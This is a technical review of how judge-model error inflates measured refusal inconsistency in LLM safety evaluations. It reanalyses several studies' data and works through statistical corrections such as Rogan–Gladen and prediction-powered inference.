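Having every judge read every response is expensive. The CyclicJudge method instead gives each response to one judge, rotating through the panel so that every judge reads an equal share. Lenient and strict judges then balance out in the average.

To test it, Zhu and colleagues had five models answer 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each, and used the same five models as judges. They estimated these variances, on a scale from 1 to 10:

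| Model tested | Questions | Responses | Judges' strictness | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

The zeros mean that the variation between responses was too small to distinguish from the other variation, not that the models always wrote the same text. "Everything else" combines random judge error with each judge's reactions to particular questions and responses. Separating the two would require repeated verdicts from the same judge on the same response, so the table gives no value for W.

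The researchers also checked how often each way of using the judges ranked the wrong model first, treating the full panel's ranking on all the data as correct.

| Use of judge calls | Wrong winner, 5 calls per question | Wrong winner, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each response | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges read each response | 27% | 2.5% |
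| Judges rotate | 20% | 0.2% |

Extra calls to a single judge hardly helped, as Anand's formula predicts. Rotation did best because it balanced the judges without using five calls on one response. Rotation can't remove a bias the whole panel shares, and the 0.2 per cent figure doesn't measure whether people would agree with the panel's ranking.

In a flip study, rotating judges between responses to the same prompt would be a mistake. Suppose a model returns the same hedged text every time, and one judge always calls it a refusal while another always calls it compliance. The study would record flips even though the responses were identical. An evaluator can avoid this by rotating judges only between prompts, so that one judge reads every response to a given prompt, or by having each judge read all the responses and calculating B and W separately for each judge.

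## How much refusal flipping has turned out to come from the judge?

Two studies of refusal flips have checked what share came from the judge, with estimates from almost none to nearly three-quarters. Larsen's study is better known, but Larsen withdrew the first version's estimate in a later version. Kadadekar found far fewer flips, but a person read the responses behind them.

### Flips in four small models

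Larsen took the first 876 distinct prompts marked unsafe in BeaverTails, a public dataset for AI safety. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each prompt under 20 sampling settings, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Llama 3.1 70B also labelled the responses from two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

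The first five columns of figures give the share of prompts with at least one flip:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 responses | Responses refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.8% | 93% |

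Qwen 3 refused most often and still had the most flips, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. Changing the judge from Claude to Llama 70B raised the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3 to 32 per cent on the same responses.

The flips in the temperature-zero column are unexpected because greedy decoding ignores the seed. Either rounding differences changed the text, or the judge gave different verdicts on the same text.

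### Two versions of the paper

The December 2025 version attributed the temperature-zero flips to the model. It listed the judge temperature as zero and reported that only 0.2 per cent of prompts with identical Llama responses received mixed verdicts, but it gave no such figure for Qwen. It put the judge's contribution to flips in general at no more than about a third.

The October 2026 version withdraws that bound and corrects the stated temperature of the Claude judge, which had run at the default of 1.0. Every flip rate in the table may therefore include some random judge error.

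The withdrawn bound came from responses that both judges had labelled. When Larsen kept only those on which Claude and Llama 70B agreed, the flip rate for the two models concerned fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent. The first version treated this 9.3-point drop as the most that judge noise could explain, and the remaining two-thirds of the flips as real.

Using two judges doesn't separate judge noise from model noise, because both judges can make the same mistake. If both label an indirect refusal as compliance, the false flip is still attributed to the model. There is no known upper limit on how many of these false flips remain in the 17.5 per cent.

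The filter can also delete real flips. If the model complies once and only one judge labels the response as compliance, the filter drops it and the prompt looks steady. The first version called its figure an upper bound rather than an estimate because of this problem. The problem is large here. By the counts in Larsen's inter-judge table, the filter kept 99 per cent of the responses that Claude had labelled refusals but only 47 per cent of the others. Most prompts drew mainly refusals, so most of the verdicts the filter removed were the ones that make a prompt count as flipped.

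The two mistakes bias the estimate in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the true share of flipping prompts could be above or below 17.5 per cent.

### Identical responses with different verdicts

The temperature-zero runs contain a better test, apparently by accident. When a model returned identical text under all five seeds, the judge scored the same response five times, as in a nested design, so any mixed verdicts were random judge error.

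Llama gave five identical responses to 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed verdicts on one of them. Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses to only 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them.

| At temperature zero | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five identical responses | 643 | 154 |
| Of these, mixed verdicts | 1 (0.2%) | 9 (5.8%) |
| Prompts with some difference in the text | 233 | 722 |
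| Of these, mixed verdicts | about 44 (19%) | 72 (10%) |
| All flips | about 45 | 81 |

The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips, which contradicts the first version's conclusion that the temperature-zero flips came from the model.

For Llama, verdicts almost never changed on prompts where the text stayed the same, but they changed on about a fifth of the prompts where it didn't. The differences in text were therefore affecting the verdicts, either because the model behaved differently or because the judge misread the wording. For Qwen, the rates were closer, at 5.8 and 10 per cent, and the difference could just about be chance.

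If random judge error had affected all 876 prompts at the rates seen on the identical responses, it would have produced one or two of Llama's flips, or 3 per cent, and about 51 of Qwen's 81, or roughly 60 per cent. These are rough extrapolations from small counts. Allowing for sampling error alone, Llama's share could be as high as 17 per cent, and Qwen's could be anything from about 30 to 100 per cent.

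The extrapolation may also fail because the prompts with identical responses are not a random sample. A one-line stock refusal is more likely than a long answer to come out the same five times, since it has fewer places where a near-tie between tokens can go the other way, and it is also easier to label. If most of the 154 Qwen texts were stock refusals, the judge probably did worse on the other 722 prompts, and 60 per cent is too low. But some of the judge's errors on those 722 would have fallen on prompts where the model had really flipped, adding nothing to the count, and that would make 60 per cent too high.

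The difference between the models is better supported than either share. The same kind of check produced mixed verdicts more than 30 times as often on Qwen's texts as on Llama's, far too large a gap to be chance. A judge's random error rate depends on the text it judges, so an evaluator who measures it on one model's texts can't assume it holds for another's.

### Why the judge's errors were probably uneven

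The judge gave different verdicts on 3.61 per cent of pairs of identical Qwen responses. If it were equally likely to misjudge every Qwen response, its error rate e would satisfy 2e(1 − e) = 0.0361, which gives e = 1.84 per cent. The any-flip formula then predicts that 31 per cent of prompts would flip over 20 responses even if the model never changed its behaviour, but only 26.3 per cent actually flipped.

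So the errors can't have been spread evenly at that rate. Sampling error could explain some of the mismatch, but a disagreement rate of 3.0 per cent would still produce every observed flip, leaving none attributable to the model. More likely, the judge's verdicts were inconsistent on a minority of borderline texts and consistent on the rest, as in the repeated-judging studies.

The judge's share of flips probably also shrinks as the model's temperature rises. If random judge error affected 5.8 per cent of Qwen's prompts at every temperature, it would account for more than 60 per cent of flips at temperature zero but about a quarter at 1.0, where 22.8 per cent of prompts flipped. This assumes that higher temperatures don't produce more borderline texts, though they may well.

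### Most flips involve partial compliance

Larsen also rescored the verdicts with two categories instead of three. Averaged over the four models, 24.9 per cent of prompts flipped with three categories. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowered this to 17.8 per cent, and counting it as refusal lowered it to 11.4 per cent.

These three figures are enough to work out which verdicts the flipping prompts had received. A prompt that flips under the three-way scoring but not when partial compliance counts as refusal must have had refusals and partial compliances only. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

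| Verdicts received over 20 responses | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusal and partial compliance only | 13.5% |
| Partial compliance and compliance only | 7.1% |
| Both refusal and compliance | 4.3% |
| Any flip | 24.9% |

Larsen's abstract describes a flip as a model refusing under some settings and complying under others. About 4 per cent of prompts, a sixth of those counted as flipping, strictly fit that description. More than half of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance, which is also the distinction on which Claude and Llama 70B disagreed most.

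The rescoring shows that most of the flips depend on a boundary that the judge's instructions left undefined. It doesn't measure judge noise either, because merging the categories also removes real changes from a clean refusal to a partial answer from the count.

Copyright requests probably add to the problem. In the December version's analysis by topic, 89 per cent of the 112 copyright prompts fell below the stability cut-off, compared with about 20 per cent of those on misinformation or hacking. In Zhang's experiment, which used different models and prompts, rewording the judge's instructions affected copyright verdicts most. It moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 39.6 points for copyright and not at all for harassment. Models may also be less consistent on copyright requests than on other topics, but neither study shows by how much.

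### A hand review of 63 flips

Kadadekar asked the narrower question of whether the size of the batch in which a server processes a request can change a refusal. The main experiment ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters under greedy decoding and compared each prompt's label across batch conditions. The labels, which came from an automated scorer, changed in 0.51 per cent of safety comparisons, against 0.14 per cent for ordinary test questions, which made refusals look unusually fragile.

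A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The other 46, or 73 per cent, were scoring mistakes. Typically, the model had refused both times in different words and the scorer had detected only one of the refusals. Kadadekar puts the corrected flip rate at about 0.16 per cent.

This is the most direct evidence that judge error can produce most of the flips in a refusal study, but it rests on only 63 cases. Sampling error alone means that the share of flips that were real could be from 18 to 39 per cent. Only one reviewer classified the cases, and rephrased refusals from very small models are probably not always easy to classify.

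The review also covered only comparisons that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false flips but not add missed ones. The 17 real flips were 0.16 per cent of all comparisons, which puts the total at roughly 10,600. If the scorer had missed a real flip in one in a thousand unflagged comparisons, there would be about 11 more, and the corrected rate would be 0.26 per cent. A pattern-based scorer could easily miss that many, for instance when a model opens with a stock refusal phrase and then answers anyway.

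The same doubt applies to the study's extension to 15 models, where pattern matching produced the labels and no one reviewed the flips by hand. Flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent and correlated strongly (0.91) with how often a model's text changed at all. Kadadekar recommends treating text changes as an early warning of fragile refusals. That may be right, but a scorer that misreads some wordings would produce the same correlation even if the models' behaviour never changed.

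### What the kernel test can show

In the last experiment, Kadadekar looked for the cause of the changes by rerunning 55 comparisons whose labels had changed. They all ran on a single type of chip, first with the standard software and then with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order.

| Software | Comparisons | Text changed | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
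| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that rounding differences caused the text to change on that setup. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model's behaviour changed. A fixed pattern rule always gives the same text the same label, so the labels could not change once the text stopped changing. The result would have been the same if the model had refused both times in all 22 flips and only the wording had differed.

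A faulty scorer can produce a false flip only when the wording changes. The kernel test removed those changes, so it would have removed false flips as well as real ones, and the fall from 22 to 0 doesn't show how much of the flipping came from the model.

Thirty-three of the 55 comparisons did not flip again under the standard software, and in most of those the text didn't change either. Even at temperature zero, which prompts flip seems to depend partly on the circumstances of the run.

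### Random errors in one study, systematic in the other

The judge errors that these two studies exposed are of different kinds, and the method that found one would have missed the other.

A majority vote could have reduced the random error seen in the nine Qwen prompts, but voting can't fix the systematic error behind the 46 false flips in Kadadekar's review.

The identical-response check would have found no mixed verdicts in Kadadekar's data and suggested a judge's share of zero, whereas a person put it at 73 per cent. The 3 per cent extrapolated for Llama likewise covers only random error. Llama's text differed on nearly all of the prompts that flipped, and Claude could have misread some refusals because of their wording. Nobody has labelled these flips by hand. A language model is surely better than a pattern rule at recognising a rephrased refusal, so a share near 73 per cent would be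 surprising, but the published data don't rule out a substantial one.

The studies also count different things. One pools responses across temperatures and uses three categories, while the other compares greedy responses between batch conditions. Averaging their results would not give a meaningful general figure for the judge's share of refusal flips.

### Repeated judging beside repeated runs

A third study comes close to measuring how much flipping comes from randomness in the judge, though it measures unsafe responses rather than refusals. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four versions of a small reasoning model, the original and three with additional safety training. They ran each version twice on the same 200 prompts with greedy decoding. Claude Opus 4.8 judged every response, and it judged the saved responses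 from the second run five times.

| Version of the model | Unsafe responses, first run | Unsafe responses, second run (majority of five verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 20 |
| Evolution strategies | 25 | 25 |
| Evolution strategies with safeguards (ESPG) | 11 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 20 | 11 |

When the text was fixed, the judge gave the same verdict all five times in 98.67 per cent of cases, and the reported vote counts imply a pairwise disagreement of about 0.6 per cent. The two runs were much less consistent. At most 1 per cent of responses were identical in both, and the model trained with GRPO looked worse than the original in the first run and better in the second.

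The totals give a minimum number of changed verdicts. For the count to fall from 20 to 11, at least nine prompts must have changed label. Across the four rows, at least 22 of 800 pairs changed, or 2.75 per cent, and the real number is probably higher because changes in opposite directions cancel. Compared with 0.6 per cent, this suggests that random judge error accounted for no more than about a fifth of the disagreement between runs. The estimate is approximate, partly because the repeated verdicts also included separate readings of the final answers.

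The other four-fifths or more of the flips occurred alongside differences in the text, but Latif and colleagues had no human labels to show how many were real. A separate comparison in the paper gives reason for caution, because repeated verdicts from the same judge agreed 95 to 99 per cent of the time, while verdicts from different judges agreed only 87 to 94 per cent. Claude Haiku called 23 per cent of a shared set of responses unsafe, GPT 16 per cent and Opus 11 per cent.

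### Evidence on larger models

Both refusal studies used small open models, and it is unclear whether their results carry over to the systems most people use. Studies of larger models have measured parts of the problem, but none seems to have fully separated judge noise from model noise using repeated responses, repeated verdicts and human labels.

Plain refusals from large models look fairly easy to judge. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two judges agreed about refusal on 99.3 per cent of 1,794 DeepSeek responses, slightly more often than on Gemini's. If one judge was wrong in each disagreement, the two were wrong equally often, and they never misjudged the same response, each had an error rate of about 0.35 per cent on DeepSeek and 1.05 per cent on Gemini. If those errors were spread evenly across responses, a model that always refuses would appear to flip on about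 2 per cent of prompts at the DeepSeek rate and 5 per cent at the Gemini rate with five responses per prompt, or 7 and 19 per cent with twenty.

Judges agree less often about soft refusals, where the model writes the requested reply but surrounds it with disclaimers that undercut it. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write replies built on rhetorical fallacies, collected five responses per request from each of four frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.97 on outright refusals but only 0.45 on soft ones. Because only about 5 per cent of responses were labelled soft refusals, that kappa means that when one judge reported one, the other agreed only about half the time. If large models increasingly hedge where they once declined, more of their responses will fall into the category that judges label least reliably.

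Judge noise also varies by topic. Messing's three judges assessed responses from four large models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the variance between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. Doubling those figures gives the chance that two verdicts on the same response disagree, which is 0.2 per cent for specialised advice and 6.6 per cent for sex crimes. The study had only one response from each model to each prompt, so it can't be used to estimate what share of flips this noise would cause.

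A judge may also have more chances to misread newer models, because their refusals vary more in wording. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 72 per cent of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical, while more recent models mostly gave reasons tied to the request. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4 per cent or fewer. A judge that relied on "I'm sorry" to detect refusals would have worked well on the older models but might miss many refusals from the newer ones.

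The same study collected responses a second time from 13 of its models. On the 138 prompts common to both rounds, the frequency of each feature of refusal style, such as apologising or offering an alternative, differed by only 3 points on average. This suggests that the averages are stable, but it doesn't rule out flips on individual prompts, because a model can refuse one prompt less often and another more often without changing its average.

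## Can judge errors be corrected for after the data are collected?

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and false-refusal rate can estimate from its verdicts how often the model refused or flipped. With a good judge, this works fairly well for the average refusal rate. It works much less well for flips, because a small error in either of the judge's rates produces a large error in the estimated flip rate.

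### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let m be the share of all verdicts that are refusals and p the true share. If the judge has sensitivity s and false-refusal rate f, then m = f + (s − f)p, and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Subtracting f removes the refusals that the judge would report even if the model never refused. Dividing by s − f is necessary because the reported rate rises only from f to s as the true rate rises from 0 to 1. With s = 0.98 and f = 0.05, a reported rate of 88.7 per cent becomes 0.837 / 0.93, or 90 per cent.

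The denominator s − f, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge distinguishes refusals from other responses. The correction multiplies any error in m by 1/J. This has little effect when J is 0.93, but the weakest judge in Gao's test had a J of about 0.05, so a one-point error in its reported rate would move the corrected rate by 19 points. If s equals f, the judge reports refusals equally often whatever the model does. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain that the verdicts then contain no information about the true rate.

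The formula can also give impossible rates. If m is 0.99 and s was estimated at 0.98 on the calibration set, the corrected refusal rate is 101 per cent. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, restricts its corrected rates to between 0 and 1 and reports them only as a check on its main results. Restricting the range is sensible for presentation, but evaluators should also report the unrestricted value, because one well outside the range suggests that the judge behaved differently on the calibration set.

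### How many labels the correction needs

If n is the number of judged responses, n₁ the number of labelled refusals in the calibration set and n₀ the number of labelled non-refusals, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ m(1 − m)/n + p² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / J²

Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. In an example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, but the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the corrected estimate's variance came from the estimate of specificity, which was based on 32 people without HIV.

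In refusal data the weak point is usually s, because most responses are refusals. Take 10,000 responses to different prompts, the judge in the first example, and 100 labels of each kind. The 95 per cent interval is about 2.8 points either side of the estimate, and more than 90 per cent of the variance comes from the 100 labelled refusals. An evaluator with 200 labels to spend should therefore not split them evenly. The allocation rule from Lee and colleagues gives about five labelled refusals for every compliance here, which shortens the interval by nearly a fifth. (The evaluator can't get this mix by picking responses according to the judge's verdicts, because that distorts s and f unless the analysis reweights the sample.)

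Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but their example is unusually favourable. Their judge marks 30 per cent of wrong answers as right and 30 per cent of all answers as right, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge had marked 50 per cent of all answers as right, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to less than 10 points would take roughly 900 labels.

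The variance formula becomes unreliable when the reported rate is close to the rate the judge's errors alone would produce. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalyses a Covid-19 survey in Santa Clara County, where 1.5 per cent of people tested positive and the test's false-positive rate was about 0.5 per cent. The distribution of plausible prevalences had a second peak at zero, which the usual approximation missed. A safety evaluator has the same problem when a judge reports 3 per cent compliance but misreads 2 per cent of refusals as compliance. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) offers intervals designed for such cases.

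### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average without estimating s or f. People label a random sample of the responses under study, and the evaluator adds the judge's average shortfall on that sample to the reported rate:

p = m + average of (human label − judge verdict)

Each human label or judge verdict counts as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose people find 181 refusals among 200 responses and the judge finds 178. The judge's rate is 1.5 points below the human rate, so the correction adds 1.5 points to the reported rate, raising it from 88.7 to 90.2 per cent.

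A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. If the judge is useless, PPI++ reduces to the average of the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unusable. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ matches the best possible method for binary labels. They also compared the methods on three datasets, each with 414 to 494 human choices between two chatbot answers, using a tenth of the choices for calibration.

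| Method | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| PPI++, or joint maximum likelihood | 27–30 points |

The table is strong evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with a poor judge, but it gives little reason to use the other methods either. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges added nothing useful. Their J values were only 0.14 to 0.46.

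Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. They assume unlimited verdicts and equal accuracy on both classes. At a true rate of 90 per cent, a Rogan–Gladen estimate then beats human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 93 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 98 per cent, the judge must be right 98 per cent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Refusal is often easier to judge. With s = 0.98, f = 0.05 and a 90 per cent refusal rate, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about three and a half times as many human labels alone.

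Rogan–Gladen does have the advantage that its calibration can remain valid when the base rate changes. Suppose an evaluator calibrates that judge on a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time. The judge underreports refusals by 1.3 points on average, so PPI adds 1.3. On a model that refuses half the time, the same judge overreports by 1.5 points, and adding 1.3 makes the estimate worse. Rogan–Gladen still recovers 50 per cent, because s and f haven't changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

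Developers may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the rate the judge would report at that limit, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. For a limit of 5 per cent compliance, the example judge would report 6.65 per cent. With 10,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the model passes only if the judge reports less than about 4.4 per cent. Increasing the labelled refusals to 1,000 raises the cut-off to 5.8 per cent, so a model that complies 3 per cent of the time, for which the judge reports 4.8 per cent, would usually pass. Feng, Shen and colleagues call the loss from not knowing the exact values of s and f the "oracle gap", and every practical method they tried had this gap, including versions of PPI.

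### Why multiplying by precision is not enough

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction. It multiplies the share of responses judged harmful by the judge's precision (the share of those verdicts that are right). This changed the results so much that, on one model, the test condition with the highest raw rate had the lowest corrected rate.

Multiplying the judge's compliance rate by its precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the compliances the judge missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are compliances, and the judge flags 60 of them along with 40 refusals. The raw compliance rate is 10 per cent, which is correct only because the 40 false alarms offset the 40 misses. Precision is 60 per cent, so the corrected rate is 6 per cent, which is too low. The human labels from Schwinn and colleagues cover only flagged responses, so they can't show how many compliances the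 correction leaves out.

Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the judge's behaviour doesn't change:

| True compliance rate | Judge reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |

The judge in this table again has s = 0.98 and f = 0.05. An evaluator who measured the judge's precision on the second model and applied that figure to the third would report 2.5 per cent compliance, two and a half times the true rate. Multiplying by precision is reasonable only if the evaluator measures precision separately for each model and has evidence that the judge misses few cases.

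### Correcting pairwise disagreement

A corrected refusal rate does not show how often a model flips between refusing and answering the same prompt. A model with a 90 per cent refusal rate might always refuse nine prompts in ten and always answer the tenth, and so never flip, or it might refuse every prompt nine times in ten, which gives a pairwise disagreement of 18 per cent.

Both cases fit one equation. If p_i is the true refusal rate on prompt i and p is the average over prompts, the model's true pairwise disagreement is

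D = 2[ p(1 − p) − Var(p_i) ]

The more the prompts differ from each other, the less room there is for variation within each one. Reported disagreement B follows the same rule, with m in place of p and the prompts' reported refusal rates in place of the true ones. The variance of the reported rates is therefore m(1 − m) − B/2. Since each reported rate is f + Jp_i, that variance is also J² times the variance of the true rates. Substituting it into the equation for D gives

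D = 2[ p(1 − p) − (m(1 − m) − B/2) / J² ]

where p = (m − f)/J. This is an original derivation from the error model, not an established method with a record of use.

It gives the right answer for a steady model. Suppose the model always refuses 90 per cent of prompts and always answers the rest, and the judge has s = 0.98 and f = 0.05. Then m = 0.887 and B = 0.0448, so the raw data suggest a disagreement of 4.5 per cent. The corrected refusal rate is 0.90, and

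D = 2[ 0.0900 − (0.1002 − 0.0224) / 0.8649 ] = 0

The correction removes all the false flips, but only because the example uses the exact error rates. With slightly different values for the same data, the result changes a great deal:

| Assumed s | Assumed f | Corrected refusal rate | Corrected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 91.0% | −2.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.05 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 89.0% | 1.9% |
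| 0.98 | 0.02 | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 89.4% | −1.2% |

Taking s as 0.97 gives a negative disagreement, which is impossible, so the error is easy to notice. Taking s as 0.99 is worse in practice, because the result, 1.9 per cent, is a believable amount of model noise.

Rearranging the formula shows why it is so sensitive:

D = (B − N) / J², where N = 2[ p s(1 − s) + (1 − p) f(1 − f) ]

N is the disagreement that the judge's errors add. The corrected disagreement is the difference between B and N, both of which are small. Each point of error in s moves it by about two points. Estimating s to within one point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 750 labelled refusals. Estimating the corrected disagreement to within half a point would take roughly 11,000 labelled refusals, even if every quantity other than s were known exactly.

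Judging each response more than once avoids part of the problem. A nested design directly measures W, the disagreement between verdicts on the same response. If all the judge's errors are random and depend only on the true label, N equals W. The resulting estimate, (B − W)/J², barely changes when s is off by a point, but it still counts systematic errors as model noise.

### When the assumptions fail

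The correction assumes that judge errors on different responses are independent once the true labels are fixed, that s and f are the same for every prompt, and that neither changes between the calibration and test data. The errors don't have to be random, so a judge that always misreads indirect refusals is no problem if every refusal has the same chance of being indirect. But a model that refuses some prompts indirectly every time violates the first two assumptions.

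Errors that repeat within a prompt make the formula overcorrect. Suppose a model always refuses, and the judge misreads every response to 2 per cent of the prompts and none of the others. Average sensitivity is 0.98, as before, but there are no flips. The formula still subtracts the flips that independent errors would have caused and returns a disagreement of −4.5 per cent. If the model had real flips on other prompts, the overcorrection could cancel them and make the model look steady.

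Refusal judges almost certainly violate the assumption of equal error rates. Partial compliance counts as not refusing, so f is an average over easy and hard cases, and the mix differs between prompts. Error rates can also depend on what the user asked. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge meant to detect harmful compliance actually detected the absence of a refusal, so it gave a positive verdict on 61 to 70 per cent of responses to harmless prompts, where every positive was an error. The study's separate refusal judge counted a response that only repeated the user's text as a refusal. An evaluator who calibrated either judge on ordinary harmful prompts would learn little about such cases.

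Calibration can also go out of date within one project. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biology research questions, replaced two of its three judges between its main test and a follow-up because the originals were unavailable. It also stopped counting non-responsive answers as refusals. Values of s and f from the main test would not apply to the follow-up. Most refusals by Anthropic's models in the follow-up came from a filter in the company's service and never reached the judges, so the judges' error rates did not apply equally to all developers even within that test.

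All these corrections also treat the human labels as correct, and mistakes in those labels can badly distort the estimate of f when compliances are rare.

### One calibration set for several models

Estimating s and f once and reusing them saves the expense of labelling responses from every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this reuse on exam questions, comparing the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

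| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Sharing the calibration set across models made the comparison worse than leaving the verdicts uncorrected. In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so one pair of error rates could not describe both. The shared correction magnified this mismatch by 1/J and put Gemma far behind, with an interval narrow enough to look convincing. Sharing labels causes the same problem for PPI++, because Fiedler shows that the only weight that keeps it unbiased under sharing is 1/J, which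 makes it the same as Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. This is good advice, but checking the difference requires labels from every model, so sharing a correction saves less labeling. The check can also miss a problem. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a lead for Qwen that didn't exist.

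Even smaller differences in judge accuracy can distort comparisons of flip rates. Suppose two models each refuse a fixed 90 per cent of prompts, and the judge recognises 98 per cent of one model's refusals but 97 per cent of the other's, perhaps because the second model words them less directly. If the correction uses s = 0.98 for both models, the corrected disagreement is zero for the first and 1.9 per cent for the second, which a team could easily report as a difference in stability.

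### Using a range for the judge's error rates

If an evaluator can't determine s and f exactly, a range may be enough. The simplest approach is to calculate the corrected disagreement for every plausible pair of values and discard the impossible results, much as Edwards and colleagues advise for prevalence. In the steady-model example, if s is between 0.97 and 0.99 and f is 0.05, the true disagreement is between 0 and 1.9 per cent. Provided the other assumptions hold, this shows that most of the raw 4.5 per cent came from the judge, but not whether the model ever flips.

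Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into the estimate. Their method estimates the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts together, while keeping the error rates within set ranges. By default, the ranges are based on the same human labels and are narrower when there are more labels. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, roughly what 10 per cent more labels would achieve. Splitting the data by the judge's confidence and fitting each part separately cut the error by up to about 30 per cent, with the largest reductions when labels were scarce.

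The ranges have to be right. In the researchers' analysis of fixed error rates, a wrong value leaves a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, errors in the judge's assumed false-alarm rate matter most. For a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time, an error in s biases the estimated rate about nine times as much as an equal error in f. The method estimates an average failure rate, and the researchers did not test it on flips.

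### Why the any-flip rate is harder to correct

Pairwise disagreement depends only on the mean and variance of the prompts' refusal rates, while the any-flip rate depends on their whole distribution. On a prompt with refusal rate p_i, the chance of at least one flip in k responses is 1 − p_i^k − (1 − p_i)^k, so averaging it over prompts requires the averages of p_i^k and (1 − p_i)^k.

Two models can have the same refusal rate and the same pairwise disagreement but very different any-flip rates:

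| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 90% of prompts | 45% of prompts |
| Sometimes refuses | 10% of prompts, half the time | 52.6% of prompts, 95% of the time |
| Never refuses | none | 2.4% of prompts |
| Average refusal rate | 95% | 95% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 5% | 5% |
| Any-flip rate over 20 responses | 10% | 34% |

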